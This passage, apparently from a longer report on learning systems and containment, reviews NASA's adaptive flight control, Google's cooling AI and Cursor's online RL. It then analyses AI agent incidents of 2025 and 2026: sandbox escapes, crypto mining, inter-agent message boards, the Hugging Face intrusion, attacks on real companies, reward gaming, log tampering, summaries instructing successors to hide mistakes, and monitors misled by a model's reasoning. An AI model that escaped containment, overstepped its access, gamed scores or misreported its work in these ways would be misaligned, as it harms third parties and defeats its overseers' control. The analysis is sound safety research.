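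Part of the explanation was a threshold chosen in a simulator. To stop the network from learning from trivial errors, the engineers had it ignore any error below 120% of those seen in simulated manoeuvres. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that the roll errors stayed below this threshold even while the aircraft was rocking. The weight that could have corrected the problem therefore hardly changed.

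Delay made the problem worse. The network's messages took about 50 to 60 milliseconds to pass between the two computers, so the aircraft always lagged a little behind the pilot's command. The network treated the lag as an error and increased a weight, which made the controller react more strongly. This caused oscillations, which produced more error and increased the weight further. A proof had guaranteed that the errors and weights would stay within bounds, but bounded errors can still make an aircraft unpleasant to fly.

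The engineers redesigned the network by changing its inputs, simplifying the thresholds and slowing its learning during aggressive manoeuvres. The average rating improved to 3, and the largest roll error in a typical manoeuvre was 7 degrees per second, compared with about 14 without learning. There were too few ratings for any of these averages to be very reliable. The pilots were also learning. One rated the damaged aircraft 5 on his first attempt without the network and 3 on a later one.

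Learning in flight eventually helped, and the flights exposed faults that the simulator had not. But the engineers fixed those faults on the ground, using recordings. They needed to fly the real aircraft to do this, although the network's own learning during those first flights did not help.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Google's data centres are the best-known industrial case. From 2016, a learned system recommended settings for fans, pumps and other cooling equipment, and people decided whether to use them. By 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. The 2018 system, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and uses neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. Among the actions that satisfy the safety constraints, it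 picks those with the lowest predicted energy use and sends them to the site.

Google used eight safeguards, in an arrangement close to Simplex:

- The AI discards any action it isn't confident about.
- Two separate systems, one in the cloud and one on site, check the chosen action.
- A monitor watches continuously for violations.
- The cloud system and the site stay in constant communication.
- After a violation, the plant goes to a neutral state.
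- Handovers are gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
- Conventional control rules can take over.
- The operators can overrule the AI at any time.

Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%, while the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. One operator was impressed that the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water. Google kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later.

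These figures come from the company, and Gamble and Gao do not compare the system with a copy that stopped learning at launch, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from continued learning. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the earlier system had already saved around 40% of cooling energy when people carried out its recommendations. The two percentages may have different baselines, but they are not evidence that the AI needed direct control to find savings. The operators had asked for the AI to have direct control because carrying out its recommendations was too much work.

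*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also does not count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning, since it may have been ordinary predictive control with a learned model. The survey points instead to a later project, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022). In live tests, a learned controller saved about 9% of cooling energy on a university campus and 13% in a building with shops and apartments, compared with the existing controllers, while keeping people about as comfortable. Its developers trained it offline because exploration in a live building is expensive and unsafe. A learner therefore doesn't always have to experiment on a real plant to get good results there, although someone must have recorded useful data.

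### Retraining on live users

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer can press a key to accept the suggestion or keep typing. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) explains how Cursor retrains the model behind Tab on these decisions.

In a simplified version, the model scores 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score of a suggestion is

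0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing it is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

This kind of training needs results from the current version of the model, so old recordings aren't enough. Each update makes the previous results slightly out of date, so Cursor has to give users a new version to collect the next batch, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This is a good argument for practising on the real system, and it also applies to learners trained in other ways whose actions determine which data they see.

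Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so a version that served all of them for two hours would answer about 33 million. If nobody saw a particular kind of failure in that time, the earlier formula would put its rate below about 1 in 11 million. Frequent updates are therefore less of a problem for a product used this heavily than for a water tank, though by the time this much evidence about a version has been collected, the next version is replacing it.

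A bad suggestion does no harm if the programmer rejects it. But suggestions are scored on acceptance, not correctness, so a faulty line that looks right scores as well as a good one. The boundary therefore still depends on programmers reading the code they accept.

By March 2026, Cursor was using the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say that it is easy to simulate a programmer's computer but hard to simulate the programmer. They can turn users' reactions into a new version in about five hours, and they test each version before release. In one comparison, live training increased the share of edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. These modest gains are among the few direct measurements of what an agent loses by training only in simulation.

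Composer also learned two ways to game its score. It made invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those attempts. Later it asked needless questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and corrected both problems. This supports Bieger and colleagues' hope that people can watch a learner and step in, but it does not support their view that a beginner is too naive to exploit its teachers.

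Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. That is probably true of visible failures, but users can't complain about a security flaw that they won't notice for a year.

### What simulators miss

In October 2026, *SO-101 Bench* compared robot controllers on the same tasks in simulation and on a real arm. Every controller did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One put an object in a bin in nine out of nine simulated attempts but three out of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot kept knocking it out of place.

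Simulators can also underestimate a controller. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one controller stacked real dishes every time but succeeded in only 34% of simulated attempts, so a designer can't just subtract a standard amount from the simulated score. Both studies found that simulators were better at ranking controllers than at predicting their success rates. A simulator can therefore help a designer choose a controller, even if it doesn't show that the controller is safe enough.

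Simulations of people have similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 language models simulating users. The models were easier for agents to deal with, which inflated the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction.

Engineers could correct one error in the simulation by weighing the real bin. They would discover the error only by trying a real robot, but that robot could run a fixed model. Similarly, Bosworth reports in *F-15 IFCS* that the real aircraft was more stable than its mathematical model predicted, which the engineers could have measured with the network switched off. The gap between simulation and reality is a strong argument for real tests and real data. It supports learning on the real machine only if the learner needs the results of its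 own latest actions, as in Cursor's case, or if conditions change too fast for engineers to retrain it elsewhere.

### How much separation costs

None of the practical cases supports giving a learner access to every control function. Google's operators set the safety constraints, NASA's flight computers enforced the network's limits, and Cursor's engineers defined the score. A water tank learner may need to move the real inlet to learn how it behaves, but it doesn't need to change its own score or switch off its monitor. The argument from practice therefore applies mainly to the boundary between the learner and the actuators.

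Google and Cursor both gave their learning programs more authority on the real system in steps, starting with suggestions. This works if mistakes at one step resemble those at the next. A program learning to control a tank learns little about a valve that sticks at full flow if it may raise the level by only 0.1 m a minute. The X-15's 64 earlier flights were good evidence about ordinary missions but poor evidence about recovery from a high-altitude spin.

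Engineers could measure the cost of separation by running three groups of similar tanks:

1. Fixed models that learned only in a simulator.
2. Fixed models that engineers retrain elsewhere on recordings from the tanks, and test before installing.
3. Learners that keep learning on their own tanks, under a guard.

Engineers would compare the simulator-only models with the retrained ones to measure how much real data helps. They would then compare the retrained models with the live learners to measure how much learning during operation adds, which is the point in dispute. In each comparison they would record time on target, floods and the number of times the guard stepped in, and would deliberately introduce worn valves and stronger pumps, much as NASA locked the tail surface. They would then repeat the comparison with wider limits on the learners.

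*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes a measure that is useful for the simulator group. It is the probability that real success exceeds a chosen threshold, given the simulated result. Suppose 30 controllers score above 90% in simulation, and 18 of them also score above 90% on real tanks. If a new controller resembles these 30 and scores above 90% in simulation, it has roughly a 60% chance of doing so on a real tank.

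If 100 learners ran for 300 hours each without a flood, engineers could be 95% confident that the average rate over those hours was below one in 10,000 hours. That figure would apply to the learning method rather than any one version, and it would go out of date as the learners kept changing. Where even one flood would be unacceptable, the engineers would need to use a smaller tank or a stand-in like the F/A-18, and show that the learner's behaviour there carried over to the real system.

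## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about boundaries and learning

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to that comparison of tanks comes from accidents. Since 2025, several developers have reported agents acting outside their limits. Some were learning programs, and others were fixed models under test. These cases bear on two disputes among the five views, over whether boundaries hold and whether the danger comes from learning or just from what a program can access.

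### Alarms during ROME's training

The coding agent ROME was still being trained when it got past the ROCK sandboxes that were supposed to contain its commands. *Let It Flow* reports that the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder or badly set traffic rules. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had issued the commands. In one case it opened a connection that could have given an outside computer remote access. It also mined cryptocurrency on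 graphics processors provided for training.

None of this was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them. The known harm was to the developers, who lost computing time and faced legal risks. They responded with more training, using tasks that contained hidden security traps and example solutions that avoided the traps.

The timing shows that a learner committed these violations, but not that learning caused them. To test that, researchers would have to run the model from before reinforcement learning in the same sandboxes and count its violations.

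### OpenAI's learners in May 2026

On 8 May 2026, OpenAI gave a learner a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files and the learner had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on that summer's events, the learner spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried to break into an internal service that supplied software packages. It failed to break in but left a file on the service.

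Four days later, another learner needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board. The agents didn't have to break into anything to exchange notes, because OpenAI had given them all the same login for downloading software.

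By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly with help from the notes. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the internet access around that time. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to early signs like these.

### The training pause of September 2026

OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and monitoring that August, after the more serious events of July. On 20 September, a learner again got out of its sandbox. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web without live internet access.

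Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes at length OpenAI's report on an agent whose search tool returned unrelated results. The agent tried other search engines, which failed, then guessed which benchmark the question came from and looked for the answer in the benchmark's data. When that didn't work, it tested the network. The system blocked a direct request to a public chatbot, but the agent found a gap in the restrictions and got through. After a successful test question, it sent the chatbot 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to reach the web.

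The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, so the episode lasted nearly three hours.

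The known contact with the outside world was a conversation with a chatbot. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that there may have been other contact, because the research firm Transluce had found signs that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend.

For the second time in three months, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the company added blocking at two independent layers and limited web requests to approved sites. OpenAI also abandoned the model and planned a new training run.

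It did so even though the reward already penalised this behaviour correctly. A penalty changes the weights only after an attempt, so it can make the next attempt less likely but can't stop the one in progress.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit security flaws with their usual safeguards switched off. The models had no direct internet access, but they could use a package service that OpenAI had just rebuilt.

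On 8 July, agents found a new way to reach the internet through that service. They looked for solutions to the test, and suggested in their written reasoning that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, might have some. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the worker programs that serve Hugging Face's data sets. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

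Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents first reached the internet, and was about their activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. An alarm on 27 June led responders to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the flaw and testing resumed on 7 July, but the agents got through again within about a day.

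After the attack, OpenAI shut down the test, removed the package service from these environments and put every sandbox in a small virtual machine. It also restricted access to the weights of the main model and related models. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Neither model was learning in the usual sense, because testing doesn't update a model's weights. But the main model, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, had trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI did not stop all training connected with it until 25 July.

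Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating mainly the events of 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026). About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, partly by tampering with logs. A higher score in this setting would normally have had no effect on the weights, so the tampering looks like a habit from training that continued after the reward had gone.

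Impossible tasks were again a major factor. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

### Four cases at Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases from a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found a fourth in August. All four came from one outside company's security exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the boundary existed only in the instructions.

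Anthropic describes what followed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026):

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it before the library removed it, within an hour. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. This happened in four runs. In the worst, the model downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
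- An internal research model broke into one outside system and stopped once its reasoning recognised the system as real. That was partly luck, since it stopped in only about 5% of cases when Anthropic reran that moment.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by mistake and tried to end the exercise. The command to do so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, but it also got into a stranger's machine and read one person's information.

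The Opus 4.6 case complicates a rule that keeps programs away from all control functions, because the agent needed a working way to end its own run. Giving it one would probably have prevented the harm.

Nobody noticed any of this at the time, though the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. The Opus 4.6 case happened in January and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It notified the victims, added monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox, and set new rules for outside testers.

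None of the four models was learning during these runs. The early Opus 4.6 was a snapshot taken before Anthropic finished training the model, but the snapshot itself did not change.

### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran a security test that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this test with the three earlier cases because the testers deliberately gave the models internet access. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly tell the agents how they could and couldn't use that access, and the institute considers this a possible cause of what happened.

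Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. The models' weights were fixed, since an outside tester cannot retrain them.

Meta and Google have confirmed cases of their own. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

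### Why the boundaries failed

The better-documented cases have different causes, and learners and fixed models appear on both sides of most divisions.

| Case | Model | Main cause | First noticed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME, 2025 | Learner | Unclear | Cloud firewall |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Learner | Shared service and login, given on purpose, then a software flaw | OpenAI staff, about two weeks after the first note |
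| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Fixed | Unknown flaws in the shared service | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, four cases | Fixed | Misconfiguration | Search of old records |
| UK test, 2026 | Fixed | Internet access given on purpose | The institute |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Learner | Overlooked gap in network restrictions | Monitor, within 15 minutes |

In every case with a clear cause, the enclosure had an opening that somebody needed or had forgotten about. A security analyst quoted by Gold in *What went wrong* points out that OpenAI's sandbox in July was not completely disconnected from the network. She suggests that companies might have to run such tests by sending engineers to plug in directly at a data centre, instead of using the cloud. Babcock and colleagues would have called that setup at least medium containment. We can therefore learn a lot from these incidents about the enclosures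 companies actually build, but little about whether a sealed machine would hold.

Some individual layers worked. In July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but the network controls blocked its direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent got out through the package service instead. About 1,200 separate sandboxes relied on that service, so a single flaw opened all of them. Multiplying the sandboxes' failure rates would have badly underestimated the risk of them all failing together, because they shared a point of failure, like the shared level sensor in the tank.

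The evidence here partly supports writers who distrust all enclosures. They predicted that a capable system would find flaws its owners had missed, and these agents did so within days, although they were far from superintelligent. The agents also found a second flaw soon after OpenAI had repaired the first. But on 19 July, some agents used a publicly known flaw that was still present on OpenAI's machines because of a lapse in ordinary maintenance.

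Instructions were the weakest boundary. In another OpenAI case, quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi, a model was told to post its results only to an internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public post. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and bypassed its sandbox to post publicly.

Monitors can also depend too much on the program they watch. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of Mythos 5's attack. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which kept describing the surroundings as a simulation, and about 50% when it could not.

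### How a fixed model adapts

The behavior of these models changed even though their weights were fixed. A language model's output depends on its weights and on its *context*, the text it is working from, which includes its instructions and the results of its earlier commands. Each failed command adds to the context and makes the model more likely to try a different one next. The agent of 20 September went from the search tool to other search engines, then to the benchmark's data and the network, within one task. It was in training, but it could have taken these steps without any change to its weights.

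Context can also make attacks less likely. When Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's case from the moment before the attack, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. With a notice on the company's system forbidding access, the rate fell to 23%, and this was mostly harmless reading. With a firm instruction from the operator, it fell to zero. OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software could reduce break-ins during the July test to under 1% of their earlier rate, with the same weights.

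Authorisation notices don't work on every model. The UK institute reported in October that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not make the model attack less often.

When a long job fills the context, the model writes a summary and continues from it, which carries its adaptation forward. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had inserted unrelated instructions, including some to disregard its normal constraints. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies left instructions in their summaries for their successors to hide mistakes from the user. One instruction was to invent missing historical data without saying so.

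Notes outside the sandbox can spread one agent's discovery to all the others, as the message board did inside OpenAI. In May and June, OpenAI's agents also wrote about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names on an old German programming wiki, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (2026). Some agents made backup pages in case the moderators deleted their posts.

An agent can also change its tools. Before the Hugging Face attack, agents installed add-ons in the package service that let later agents run commands on that service. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access without having to make the original discovery themselves.

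One agent with a blank context and no stored notes is close to a fixed model, but 1,200 agents that read and extend the same notes meet the definition of a learner quite well, even if no weights change. Drexler's precaution of restarting from a saved copy would not have been enough here, because it clears the agent's memory but leaves the notes on the server. The operators would have had to wipe everything the agents could write to.

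### How training changed conduct

Weight changes still mattered. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, a learner had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The learner gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, a learner had to give a post a particular time through an interface that couldn't set times. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

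Over part of a training run behind the July model, learners probed systems outside their task more often. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but the more serious kinds rose sharply. These changes are the best evidence for keeping learners in particular behind a boundary. OpenAI could repair the package service in a day, but what the model had learned from using it stayed in the weights. After the repair, the agents set up a new message board by a different method.

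The evidence is inconclusive because nobody trained the same model in a sealed environment for comparison. OpenAI suspects that the note-passing grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together through an official tool. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July attack, though in a smaller role.

At Anthropic, training mostly had the opposite effect. Anthropic measured "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence or the rules in whatever way lets it continue the task. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning and 1.7 near the end. A model in training may therefore be more or less dangerous than the finished model, and testing the finished model won't show which.

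In something close to a controlled experiment, Anthropic also took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training, with an average score of about 5.2, and trained it further in respecting limits. Some of the training tasks were impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting that. The copy's average score fell to about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of this training out of the released model because it had weak evidence that they made models lazy, and because its employees found the version without them much more usable. It now considers the omission a mistake.

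Another experiment used a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack. Eight ordinary Claude models never carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit faulty scoring carried it out in 38% of runs.

Anthropic also tested the ordinary models in two other simulations. In one, a model couldn't finish its coding task without probing or leaving its sandbox. The other was a security exercise with no solution inside its permitted area, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside system or planting harmful code.

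| Model | Tried to leave the sandbox | Severely harmful action in the security exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

The two columns don't correspond closely. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises, so rarely leaving the sandbox doesn't show that a model behaves well in general.

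Anthropic later tested models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Both models had the same access and neither was learning during the test, so the difference came from the models.

It is uncertain how far these numbers apply outside tests, because the models' reasoning often raises the possibility that they are being tested. In the security exercise, every harmful run included reasoning that treated the machines or the people as fake, which they were. The measured rates could be too high if a model would hold back when its reasoning treated the victims as real, or too low if a model behaves better when its reasoning raises the possibility that it is being checked. Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility of a test more often than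 other recent Claude models, and the UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often and mentioned being tested more often. Part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% may come from better recognition of tests.

Even if the whole improvement is real, agents still need a boundary. Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 impossible tasks a day, and one sandbox in 100 has a gap that an agent would find if it looked. If agents look in 39% of tasks, about four escape every day. If they look in 3.1%, about one escapes every three days. Closing nine-tenths of the gaps would cut either rate by a factor of ten.

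### The European Commission's inquiries

The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the European Commission had by mid-October 2026 asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But all the cases above happened during training or testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers tests like these. If they are right, the Act applies to the fixed model that a company sells but not to the learner it came from, although the learner may have weaker safeguards and more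 room to do harm.

### Data that would settle the two questions

Public reports of failures rarely include the total number of runs. Anthropic's first review is an exception. Its three cases involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Most of those models probably had a solvable task and no reason to look further, so the low rate offers limited reassurance. A more useful figure would be the share of harmful runs among those with an impossible task and an open connection.

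The count of failures is also incomplete. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens more incidents since July, according to Kahn. Australia's government learned in September about a June intrusion.

To find out whether boundaries hold, developers would need to publish how often agents tried to cross each kind of boundary, how often they succeeded, and how long it took anyone to notice. If agents made 3,000 independent attempts on one design and none succeeded, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. The attempts would not be independent if the agents shared notes, and the estimate would not apply to a more capable model.

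Researchers could separate the effects of learning from those of access by starting with two copies of one partly trained model. They would train the first in sealed sandboxes and the second in sandboxes with a gap like the one at OpenAI in May, on a replica network so that no real systems were at risk. They would then freeze both copies and test each with tight and with loose access. If the copies behaved alike under loose access, access would be the main problem. If the second copy broke out far more often, its learning would have made it more dangerous. Researchers could repeat the tests with shared notes, and again with the notes wiped after every run, to measure how much the copies adapt without any change to their weights.

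According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. Developers could begin to answer these questions with the saved model versions and reward records they already have. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.
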